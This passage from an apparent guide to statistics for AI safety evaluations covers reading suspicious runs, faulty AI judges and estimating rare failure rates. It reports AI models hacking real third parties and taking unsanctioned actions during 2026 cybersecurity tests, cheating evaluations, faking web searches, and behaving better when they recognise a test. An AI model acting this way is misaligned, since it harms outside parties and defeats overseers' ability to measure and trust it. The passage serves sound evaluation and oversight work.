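The t fit does far better than the mean and standard deviation, but the median and MAD do about as well with less work. They also still separate the failures when failures make up 25% of the runs, where the t fit has broken down. For a single set of scores, sorting the runs by harm score is even simpler. It gives nearly the same list as sorting by t weight, apart from some unusually low scores, because the weight depends only on distance from the location. A plot of 1,000 scores with 100 of them at 95 would also show the problem at once. Masking is a good reason to avoid the three-deviation rule, but it doesn't show that an evaluator needs a t model.

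The weights are more useful when the model gives each scenario its own expected score. Suppose ordinary runs score about 40 in one scenario, because the task carries some risk, and about 2 in another. A score of 45 is unremarkable in the first scenario, but a 30 in the second is alarming. Sorting by score puts the 45 first. With a scale of 1.69, as in the worked example, the weights are 0.39 for the 45 and 0.02 for the 30, so sorting from the lowest weight up puts the 30 first.

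Giving each scenario its own expected score also means that low weights miss consistent failures, because a low weight marks only a run whose score was unexpected for its scenario. If a system fails every run of a scenario with a score of 95, the expected score is 95, the residuals are zero and every run gets the largest possible weight. Evaluators therefore also need to read the runs with the highest scores, whatever their weights.

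They also have to decide how far down the list to read. In the original example, with five failures, a cutoff weight of 0.3 corresponds to about 6 points from the centre, or three standard deviations of the ordinary runs. If the ordinary scores were normally distributed, they would have only two or three ordinary runs to read besides the five failures. If the ordinary scores had a long upper tail, more ordinary runs would have weights below the cutoff.

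### Checking a low-weight run

An evaluator can take each run on the list through the same steps:

1. Read the transcript, including the tool calls and their results, and write down what the system did before looking at the grader's explanation.
2. Check the tools and the environment for crashes, missing files and differences from the task's specification.
3. Compare the grader's reasons with the transcript and the final state of the environment, then run the grader again on the same transcript.
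4. Classify the run as an error, a real failure or undecided, and record the evidence. A run is an error only if the system did not do what the score implies. A fault in the setup is not enough.
5. Rescore the errors where the transcript allows it, and exclude the rest. Leave undecided runs out of the main analysis, and count them as failures in a second one.

Suppose an evaluator checks 12 low-weight runs out of 1,000 and finds five real failures, four errors that nobody can rescore and three undecided runs. The failure rate is 5 in 993, or 0.50%, in the main analysis, which excludes the undecided runs, and 8 in 996, or 0.80%, in the second, which counts them as failures. If the highest acceptable rate is 0.6%, the decision-maker needs to know that the decision depends on the three undecided runs.

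Running the grader again catches only its random mistakes. A grader that misreads a certain kind of log will probably misread it the same way twice, so a person or a different grader also has to check the log.

Running the task again tests the system instead of the grader, but a real failure may not recur. A system that fails in 5% of its runs of a scenario will more often than not get through ten more without failing. Restarting the run from a point shortly before the failure is more informative. When Anthropic did this with runs from its 2026 security incidents, one model that had stopped its attack in the original run continued it in most of the repeats, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

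Whether a strange run counts as an error also depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each attempting 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. One model refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts, and its success rate included these as ordinary unsolved tasks. AISI treated the refusals as a serious fault in its results, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could solve the task. The same refusals would be valid results in a test of what the model is willing to do.

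The refusals had the same score as any other unsolved attempt, so no analysis of the scores could have picked them out. The researchers noticed refusals while reading a sample of transcripts, then learned how common the refusals were by plotting transcript lengths. About 30% of that model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and almost all of the model's messages in them were versions of the same apology.

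Reading every run in full is rarely practical, since many of these transcripts contained more than 10,000 words. AISI combined manual reading with keyword searches and a second language model that labelled messages. AISI and Meridian Labs have since built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this work, and AISI recommends a seven-step review procedure. Automated labels can also be wrong, so a person who has read the run should make the final classification of a possible catastrophe.

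Once evaluators have classified the low-weight runs, they have much less reason to publish the t location as a safety score. It was meant to protect the result from measurement errors, and the evaluators have now corrected or removed the errors among those runs. The remaining failures are real failures of the system, and each should count as much as any other run.

### Exclusion rules and missing scores

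An evaluator who decides which runs to exclude after seeing the results can explain away the bad ones without meaning to. It is safer to write the exclusion rules first and base them on facts that do not depend on what the system did, such as a server outage between two logged times. The rules should then apply to every run, whatever its score.

Checking only the low-weight runs biases the estimated failure rate, even if the analyst classifies each of them correctly. Suppose ten of 1,000 runs are real failures, but the grader gives five of them ordinary scores and gives five harmless runs an extreme score of 95. The number of extreme scores then happens to equal the true number of failures, ten. An analyst who reads those ten runs will correctly remove the five false alarms and report five failures, half the true number. To find failures that received ordinary scores, the analyst also has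 to check a random sample of ordinary-looking runs just as carefully.

Dropping crashed or unscored runs before fitting the model can hide real failures, because the failure may have caused the crash or the missing score. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong directory may also delete files the grader needs. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 runs crash, including three of the five failures. Dropping the crashed runs leaves two failures in 980, so the failure rate appears to be 0.2% instead of 0.5%. The dropped runs have no weights, so they never appear on the reading list. Until the evaluator reads those 20 transcripts, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.2%, if none of them failed, to 2.2%, if all of them did.

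Filling in a default score can be worse. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies AI judges whose software records a fixed value, such as 0, when it can't extract a score, including when the judge refuses to answer. On one benchmark, this happened 3.4% of the time on average and 33% of the time with the smallest judge. Judges may well refuse to score transcripts full of dangerous material, so on a harm scale where 0 means harmless, some of the worst runs could get the best possible score. In the worked example, a score of 0 has a weight of 0.39, above the cutoff of 0.3, so the evaluator would not read those runs either.

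### When the outlier is a faulty judge

Acharya and colleagues focus mainly on panels of AI judges that all score the same answer. Discounting outliers is right in principle here, for the same reason it was for Newcomb. The answer does not change from one judge to the next, so an outlying score is evidence about the judge.

They use Huber's contamination model. With probability 1 − αᵢ, judge i is competent and gives a score that is correct on average. With probability αᵢ the judge is faulty, and the score can be anything. If the true score is y* and judge i's faulty scores average μᵢ, the mean of N judges is wrong on average by

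(1/N) × Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y*).

Adding judges does not remove this bias if the new judges fail in the same way. Acharya and colleagues prove that the bias has no upper limit, but their proof relies on scores far outside the scale. If the software rejects any score outside 0 to 100, the bias cannot exceed 100 times the average αᵢ.

RoPoLL replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. With one score per judge, this is the ordinary median. Judges often rate several qualities at once, and the geometric median treats each judge's ratings as a single point. Suppose the true ratings on two scales from 0 to 5 are 2.5 and 2.5, and a faulty judge gives 0 and 5. Each rating is within its scale, but together they are about 3.5 points from the true ratings, so the judge gets a low weight.

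The algorithm for the geometric median is another form of IRLS, in which each judge's weight is one over the distance from the current estimate. A judge's pull on the result therefore stays constant as their scores move further away, whereas in a t fit it shrinks. The geometric median stays bounded as long as fewer than half the judges are faulty, so a panel of three can tolerate only one faulty judge.

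The researchers tested the method on panels of three judges drawn from 13 open models, with some of the scores replaced by faulty ones. On a benchmark with ratings from 0 to 4, they replaced 30% of the scores with random extremes. A panel of small judges then had a typical error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The largest single judge, with 18 times as many parameters as the panel, had an error of 1.55 when 30% of its scores were faulty.

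When 40% of the scores were wildly off the scale, one panel's error was about 4,951 with the mean and 9.2 with the geometric median. This was the most dramatic result, but it is less useful to an evaluator because a simple range check would have caught most of those scores. When the faulty scores were all 0, the two methods differed little. With no faults added, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and usually about 1% higher. The mean was also slightly better when the researchers added only random noise around the true score. The geometric median therefore protects against judges that fail in a biased way and adds little error otherwise, although the researchers mostly tested it at fault rates well above the rates at which their software failed to read a score.

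A lone dissenting judge can still be right. The theory assumes that competent judges are correct on average and that faulty ones are a minority, but judges may share a blind spot. The judges' scores in these experiments correlated at 0.49 to 0.71, and Acharya and colleagues estimate that a panel of three is equivalent to only about one and a half independent judges. Suppose two judges trust an agent's own summary of its work and give the run a harm score of 5. The third notices in the tool log that the agent deleted a customer database and gives the run a 95, but the median is still 5.

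When only one judge flags a run as catastrophic, the chance that it is right depends on how often judges miss catastrophes and how often they raise false alarms. Suppose three judges score each run, 0.5% of runs are catastrophic, and each judge misses 30% of the catastrophes and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other runs. If the judges err independently, a run flagged by exactly one of them has a 24% chance of being a catastrophe. If false alarms are ten times as common, the chance is 3%, still six times the base rate. If false alarms stay at 0.1% but the two silent judges always miss the same catastrophes, perhaps because they are versions of one model, the chance is about 50%.

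In the independent case, the median is usually right about a 5, 5, 95 split, but an evaluator who relied on it would discard a run with a one in four chance of being a catastrophe. It is better to combine the judges' scores robustly within each run, count every run equally, and add any run on which the judges disagree sharply to the list of runs to read.

### Failures that the score does not record

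Weights are calculated from scores, so two runs of the same scenario with the same score get the same weight, whatever happened in them. In the worked example, a catastrophe that scores 5 gets a weight of 1.25, the largest possible. Changing ν or using a different robust method will not reveal it.

The security incidents of 2026 happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an AI system has to find a piece of data hidden in a simulated network. A score for finding the data doesn't show whether the system also acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise.

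In July 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six that made up three incidents. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, in a single run from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, in seven runs, and nothing else of similar or greater severity. The first review had left out the missed transcripts before anyone judged them, so a review that finds nothing is reassuring only if the evaluator can show which runs it covered.

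The other case involved far fewer runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation with seven models, and finds 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. The tenth was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models had none in 44 runs. The overall rate of 8% therefore hides a rate of 21% for Claude Mythos 5. AISI also reports that the actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, so the ten runs are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

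AISI learned of these actions from unusual data transfers detected by its general security monitoring, not from the evaluation itself. AISI then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

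Both organisations found it hard to separate faults in the setup from failures of the models. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. By September, after a fuller analysis, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. AISI found that it had misconfigured the task prompt in some runs, but the models also took unsanctioned actions in runs with the correct instructions. Its follow-up, AISI (2026), examines how alignment failures contributed.

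A second analysis that counted undecided runs as failures would have kept Anthropic's six runs visible during the weeks when the company leaned towards the milder explanation.

To find failures that the score misses, an evaluator has to look at runs with ordinary weights. Reading a random sample helps, but if five failures are hidden among 1,000 runs, a sample of 100 has only about a 41% chance of including at least one. Automated scans can cover every transcript, provided that they check for something the grader did not. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using such tools to find and fix cheating in CAISI's own evaluations. Scans can reveal cheating that the score misses, because a system that cheats successfully usually gets a good score.

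Changing what the score measures is better still. Records from outside the transcript, such as network traffic, gave AISI its first warning, and a harm score could include them. If AISI had graded each run from 0 to 100 for actions outside the exercise, its ten runs could have stood out from the other 112, and either a t fit or a simple sort would then have put them at the top of the reading list.

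## Estimating the rate of rare failures directly

Once an evaluator has read the suspicious runs and decided which are real failures, they can estimate the failure rate without a robust fit by dividing the number of failures by the total number of runs. The count also puts limits on the true rate, even when the evaluator finds no failures.

### Limits from a count

The binomial model gives an exact 95% interval for the failure rate p, called the Clopper–Pearson interval. After k failures, the lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would.

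The worked example has five failures in 1,000 runs, which gives an interval of 0.16% to 1.2%. The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.06% to 0.94%. Both limits are too low, and underestimating the upper one is more dangerous because a release decision usually depends on how high the failure rate could be.

If none of n runs fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00. After 1,000 clean runs, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs if none fails, or about 47,000 if one does.

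The 3 is for a one-sided 95% confidence limit, and stricter limits need a larger number. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses two-sided 99% intervals, so its upper limit for a model with no failures in a million trials is 5.3 per million.

All of these limits assume independent runs. If the five failures all came from one scenario, the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 200 independent ones. The interval for one failure in 200 is 0.01% to 2.8%, which is more realistic for that data set than 0.16% to 1.2%.

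### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, a rate of 0.0043%. The exact 95% confidence interval, 0.0016% to 0.0093%, is too narrow because four of the six runs repeated one scenario and hit the same company. Counting three incidents instead of six runs gives an interval of 0.0004% to 0.0062%. Neither interval accounts for the break-in that the review missed.

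This rate does not apply to ordinary use, because the tasks told the models to break into a computer system, the models ran without the misuse classifiers and monitoring that protect the released versions, and a configuration mistake had given them internet access. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

The rate can also be far too low. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the original incidents, was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models were in about 30%. The 0.0043% figure therefore probably reflects how rarely the original runs put a model in that situation more than how the model behaved in it.

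### Small rates at high volume

Multiplying the limits by the number of uses gives the range of failure counts an operator should plan for. The table assumes that the uses resemble the tests and that the runs were independent. The rows without failures use the rule of three.

| Test result | Failure rate | Failures expected in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | 0.16% to 1.2% | 1,600 to 11,600 |
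| 0 in 1,000 | up to 0.3% | up to 3,000 |
| 6 in 141,006 | 0.0016% to 0.0093% | 16 to 93 |
| 0 in 1,000,000 | up to 0.0003% | up to 3 |

A thousand clean runs is thus compatible with 3,000 failures in a million uses. Kim and colleagues give a real figure of this kind. GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided violations 99.9441% of the time on OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks, and the remaining 0.0559% comes to 559 violations per million queries. (Benchmark prompts are not a sample of ordinary queries, so the real number could be quite different.)

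When failures are rarer, a test may contain none. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a chat model that tends to give in to a forbidden request on only one prompt in 100 million. A million-prompt test would almost certainly miss the problem, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred such prompts.

Measuring a failure rate precisely takes even more runs than bounding it. For a failure rate p, reducing the standard error to one tenth of p takes about 100 failures, and so about 100/p runs. If one run in 100,000 fails, that is ten million runs.

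### Random samples and red-teaming

Estimating how often a model will fail in real use requires runs that resemble real use. OpenAI gets such runs by replaying old conversations with a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method as an addition to the company's safety review before release.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models.

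The researchers checked their forecasts after the models were released. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers blame most of their large errors on differences between the test set-up and the live product, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

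Predicting that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model took far fewer resources than the simulation and was about as accurate overall. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, it was more accurate in 8, so it is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the previous one.

Replayed conversations are also harder to distinguish from real use than traditional evaluations are. When the researchers had a model judge whether transcripts came from tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make the measured failure rate too low regardless of the number of runs.

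Red-teamers search for inputs that make the system fail, so the share of their attempts that succeed depends on their skill and patience as well as on the system. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the 50 transcripts prove that the failures can happen and help developers fix them, but the 5% is not a failure rate for users. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, say that such searches reveal where and how a model fails, but not how likely it is to fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, say that an optimised search can find failures too rare to come up in practice and can miss common ones by targeting the wrong inputs.

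Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with a test set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. To estimate rates from this set, they had to fit a line relating earlier models' results on it to those models' actual rates in use. Where a misbehaviour's rate changed by at least half, the set correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in only 7 of 13 cases, compared with 12 of 13 for the simulation.

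An evaluator can estimate how often a model fails under attack by defining the attacker precisely. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* treats conversations as paths through a graph of queries and draws paths at random under stated rules, including adaptive rules that imitate someone steering the model towards a harmful answer. A second AI system judges the responses, and the Clopper–Pearson method converts the counts into confidence limits on the failure rate. This rate applies to attackers who follow those rules, but the method doesn't estimate how many users do so.

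Random sampling can also miss failures that are very rare. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million. The chance is a little under 10%. They suggest that future versions could deliberately oversample dangerous cases and then correct for the oversampling.

### Importance sampling

That correction is called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request, by sampling from a less safe version of the same model:

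1. Make the less safe versions. The researchers compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes.
2. Keep these versions close to the original, by blending in the original's token probabilities or by letting the original take over after the first few tokens. Choose the best settings on a tenth of the requests.
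3. Draw answers from the chosen version, and have an AI judge mark the harmful ones.
4. Give each harmful answer the weight p/q, where p is the probability that the original model would write that exact answer and q is the probability that the less safe version would.
5. Add up these weights and divide by the total number of answers, including the harmless ones.

Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, the less safe version does so half the time, and the ratio p/q is the same for all harmful answers. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 500 of 1,000 answers from the less safe version are harmful, so their weights add up to about 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of about 0.0001, which matches the original's true rate. A sample of 1,000 answers from the original would most likely contain no harmful ones.

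The method works for any mixture of answers. An answer drawn with probability q gets weight p/q, so on average it contributes q × p/q = p.

Importance weights and t weights both make extreme results count for less, but for different reasons. An importance weight is small because the evaluator has oversampled that kind of answer, and it cancels the excess exactly, however bad the answer is. A t weight is small because the score lies far from the rest, even though the evaluator has not oversampled such runs. In the worked example, the five failures are 0.5% of the runs but have only 0.0009% of the total t weight. Importance weights reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the target quantity without changing it, whereas t weights replace the mean with a different quantity.

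Angell and colleagues tested the method on the 313 harmful requests and five models from their repeated-sampling experiment. With 1,000 answers per request, its estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and about 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. It also worked for estimating the rates of flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless but leading questions, where it helped most with the rarer behaviour.

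These estimates can also change greatly with the wording of a request. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to break the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. To estimate the rate for real users, an evaluator therefore has to sample wordings as well as answers.

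The smallest estimates are hard to check. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary samples give an interval of 0.05% to 0.18%, and the researchers excluded requests with no harmful answers from the comparison. One of their estimates is five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any feasible number of samples. If the original model can give a kind of harmful answer that its less safe version almost never writes, the sample will probably not contain it, and the estimate will be too low without the results revealing the error. An evaluator also needs access to the model's weights to steer it, and the researchers have so far tried the method only on single replies from models without extended reasoning.

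### Choosing inputs that fail

Kim and colleagues oversample the inputs on which the model fails, without changing the model. They wrote nine templates for school mathematics problems, varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each, and tested three small models that rarely get such problems wrong. The "five nines" in the paper's title means 99.999% accuracy.

The failures followed patterns. On a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The cross-entropy method uses such patterns. It starts by sampling every name and number equally often, then shifts the sampling towards the values that appear in failures, and repeats this ten times. A share of the sampling stays uniform so that no input becomes impossible. The final estimate weights each failure by p/q, as before, where p and q are now the probabilities of choosing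 that input under the original and the shifted sampling.

The largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where uniform sampling needed 156 times as many trials to get an equally narrow interval. Most gains were above twofold, but a few settings showed none. The estimates were precise enough to distinguish between models that all exceeded 99.9% accuracy. On one template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed in 0.0614% of trials and gpt-oss-20b in 0.0254%.

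A "failure" in these experiments is a wrong majority vote among several answers to the same problem. The gain of 156 came from votes among 16 answers, and the same model and template gained only 1.06 with votes among four. Voting removes random errors and leaves systematic ones, which are easier to target. That may be what the user wants for a mathematics answer, but for an agent with access to a customer's files it would hide the failures that matter, because a system that deletes the files in one attempt out of 16 would pass every vote. The researchers expect the method to help less with single answers.

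The published savings are also somewhat optimistic for a new evaluation because they come from the best combinations of sample sizes that the researchers tried, which an evaluator would not know in advance. To make the experiments feasible, the researchers also drew repeatedly from 16 to 40 stored answers per problem instead of generating new ones.

### Reaching severe failures in steps

Subset simulation, an older method from engineering, breaks a small probability into larger ones. If one run in ten is at least slightly bad, one in ten of those is worse, and one in ten of those is a disaster, the probability of a disaster is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. In general,

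P(disaster) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(disaster given the last F),

where each event F is a more severe version of the one before. The evaluator can estimate each factor from a moderate number of runs.

Eshra and colleagues apply this to language models in a system called RareTrap. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and ranks them by how severe the response is. The worst tenth sets the first threshold. RareTrap then makes small random changes to those 100 prompts and keeps a change only if the new response still passes the threshold. This step takes 900 new runs and produces a new set of bad responses. The worst tenth of that set determines the next threshold, and the process repeats until enough responses reach the target.

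One target failure was a response of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. The first three each contribute a factor of 0.1, and about a third of the last set of runs reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated rate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or 0.034%. This estimate took 3,700 runs. Direct sampling with the same number of runs would have found only one or two such responses. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, had a rate of 1.3%.

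The researchers also tested ten open models and a second behaviour, endless repetition. In four comparisons, the average of five RareTrap estimates fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They do not claim that the estimates are accurate for events much rarer than the ones in these comparisons.

These rates depend on the inputs. RareTrap builds each prompt by filling 40 slots with tokens, which it produces from random numbers with the help of a second model. Changing that second model could change the rate drastically. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B produced overlong responses to 54.5% of prompts built with its own vocabulary and 0.9% of those built with another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a common standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

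Subset simulation also needs a measure of severity with intermediate values, which a pass-or-fail grade lacks. The harm scores in the worked example would be little better, because no run scores between the ordinary runs and the failures at 95. If a run that scores 9 is no closer to a catastrophe than one that scores 5, small changes to the worst ordinary runs will not lead to the failures. The evaluator would need a different measure of severity, such as the number of safeguards the agent bypassed before it stopped.

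### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

The methods described so far produce the failure and then correct the estimate of its frequency. Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures that have not yet happened, using each query's elicitation probability. This is the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 can look safe in a test that samples one answer per query.

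Their method uses only the highest elicitation probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails, suggests that if each probability p is transformed to −log(−log p), the top values often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

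For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, and the top 0.1% have probabilities above one in 10,000. The natural logarithm of the threshold goes from −13.8 to −9.2, which shrinks its magnitude to two thirds. The line predicts that the magnitude will shrink by the same ratio each time the queries become ten times rarer. One query in 10,000 should then have a probability above about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 above about 1.7%.

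In the main test, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast results for up to 90,000 queries, or 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one harmful output. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of only the highest-scoring ones. The table gives the factor by which each forecast was typically off, calculated from average errors on a logarithmic scale.

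| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in deployment | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |

Despite the factor of 50, the average error was below two percentage points because the probabilities of these exact outputs were so small. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while the log-normal curve's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a key piece of information. The typical error in that test was a factor of 1.5, and forecasts of whether any query's probability would exceed one half were right three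 times in four.

The log-normal curve fails because the bulk of the data determines its tail, which is much the same reason the t curve fails in the worked example. Using only the top ten values avoids this problem but makes the forecast sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. This method also assumes the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones, and the researchers checked its forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude.

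Schwarzer and Niekum found a case where the forecast was consistently too optimistic. They used real user prompts with a toxicity label and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast of the highest probability was too low. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

They trace such errors to the assumptions that the top values stay close to the line far beyond the test and that the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear among 1,000 test queries but common enough to appear among a million, the line describes only the other prompts. This is another case of the gap between the ordinary runs and the failures.

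Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that the forecast fits it. Each training round splits the inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, and penalises errors in the forecast from one to the other. The training may only lower risk scores, to keep the model from becoming predictably dangerous. On new inputs, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in a password-guarding game and a simple grid world. A gentler version for the toxic prompts typically gave about a threefold improvement.

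### Fitting the tail

An evaluator can apply extreme value theory to the harm scores themselves. In the method called peaks over threshold, the analyst chooses a high threshold u, keeps only the scores above it, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses y = score − u. Among runs above the threshold, the probability of an excess greater than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a scale and ξ is the tail index. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large scores remain possible. If ξ is zero, the tail falls exponentially, and if ξ is negative, it ends at a maximum. A t distribution has a tail index of 1/ν, so ν = 4 corresponds to ξ = 0.25. The difference is that in a t fit the ordinary runs largely determine the tail, while here they have no influence beyond the choice of threshold.

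In the worked example, with the threshold at the 95th percentile, the fit uses 45 ordinary runs and the five failures. It gives ξ ≈ 1.3 and puts between one and two runs in 1,000 above a score of 50. The true figure is five in 1,000, so this is much closer than the t fit's six in a million. But the fit also puts almost one run in 1,000 above 100, the top of the scale, and ξ has a standard error of about 0.3. Counting the five failures directly is simpler and more accurate.

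Zhou tested whether the tail index adds anything when evaluators compare models. Four open models completed prompts from a standard toxicity benchmark, and a classifier scored each completion from 0 to 1. Before the main experiment, Zhou fixed five conditions for believing a difference in tail index:

1. The two models have practically the same mean score.
2. They have practically the same average over their worst tenth.
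3. Each has enough scores above the threshold, at least 500.
4. A statistical test finds that the generalized Pareto curve fits the scores above the threshold.
5. The tail index stays about the same when the threshold moves slightly.

A difference also had to be larger than 0.10, with intervals that did not overlap.

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared a small model with a copy whose inputs had random noise added. The tail index was 0.69 for the original and 0.97 for the noisy copy, and the curve fitted well in both cases. With 30,000 prompts, the values were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

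The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold for each version. The standard error of a tail index is about (1 + ξ)/√m, where m is the number of scores above the threshold, so the difference had a standard error of about 0.26. A gap of 0.28 could therefore easily arise by chance. Under Zhou's formula, detecting a true difference of 0.10 requires at least 1,570 scores above the threshold, or 31,400 prompts when the threshold is the 95th percentile. Detecting a difference of 0.05 requires four times as many.

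Even with 30,000 prompts, all four models seemed to have very heavy tails, with indices between 0.9 and 1.2, and three of the four fits failed the goodness-of-fit test. The classifier caused this because it cannot score above 1 and gives nearly the same score to very different toxic texts. Zhou replaced each score s with log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. At the 99th percentile, all four fits then passed, and the tails were no longer heavy, with indices between −0.18 and 0.00.

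One more false result appeared on the new scale. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, two models differed by 0.139 and their intervals did not overlap, but the difference did not persist at neighbouring thresholds. None of the six pairs of models met all the conditions.

This is weaker evidence against the tail index than it sounds. Only one pair had similar enough means and worst-tenth averages for a fair comparison. Its difference was 0.095, just under the limit, and the procedure would detect a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. The procedure does accept differences in simulations, but Zhou has not yet found a real data set in which it does. The three false alarms are more instructive than the final result, because each could have been mistaken for a discovery.

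Fitting a tail to harm scores from 0 to 100 is prone to the same mistakes. Catastrophes pile up near the top of the scale, as toxic texts did near 1, and few evaluations have 1,570 runs above a high threshold. Tail fitting is more likely to work when harm has a natural unit and varies by degree, such as money lost or computing time wasted. With several hundred large losses and a tail index that stays steady as the threshold moves, an insurer could reasonably estimate how often a loss will exceed the worst one so far by a moderate factor. The same curve cannot be used to estimate the rate of a kind of failure that never occurred in the test. The evaluator can only bound that rate with the rule of three, and only for the conditions that the test covered.

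## Reporting the runs and judging someone else's score

Even an evaluator who fits the t model carefully, reads every suspicious run and counts the failures will hide those failures from readers by publishing only the fitted location. A report can cover both the typical run and the failures in seven lines.

### The thousand runs as a report

Writing up the worked example requires a few more invented details. Suppose the evaluator ran 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the five failures came from five different scenarios. Suppose also that a server outage cut off 12 runs, which the evaluator read and then repeated. The ± figures in the table are standard errors.

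| | Full report | One-number report |
|---|---|---|
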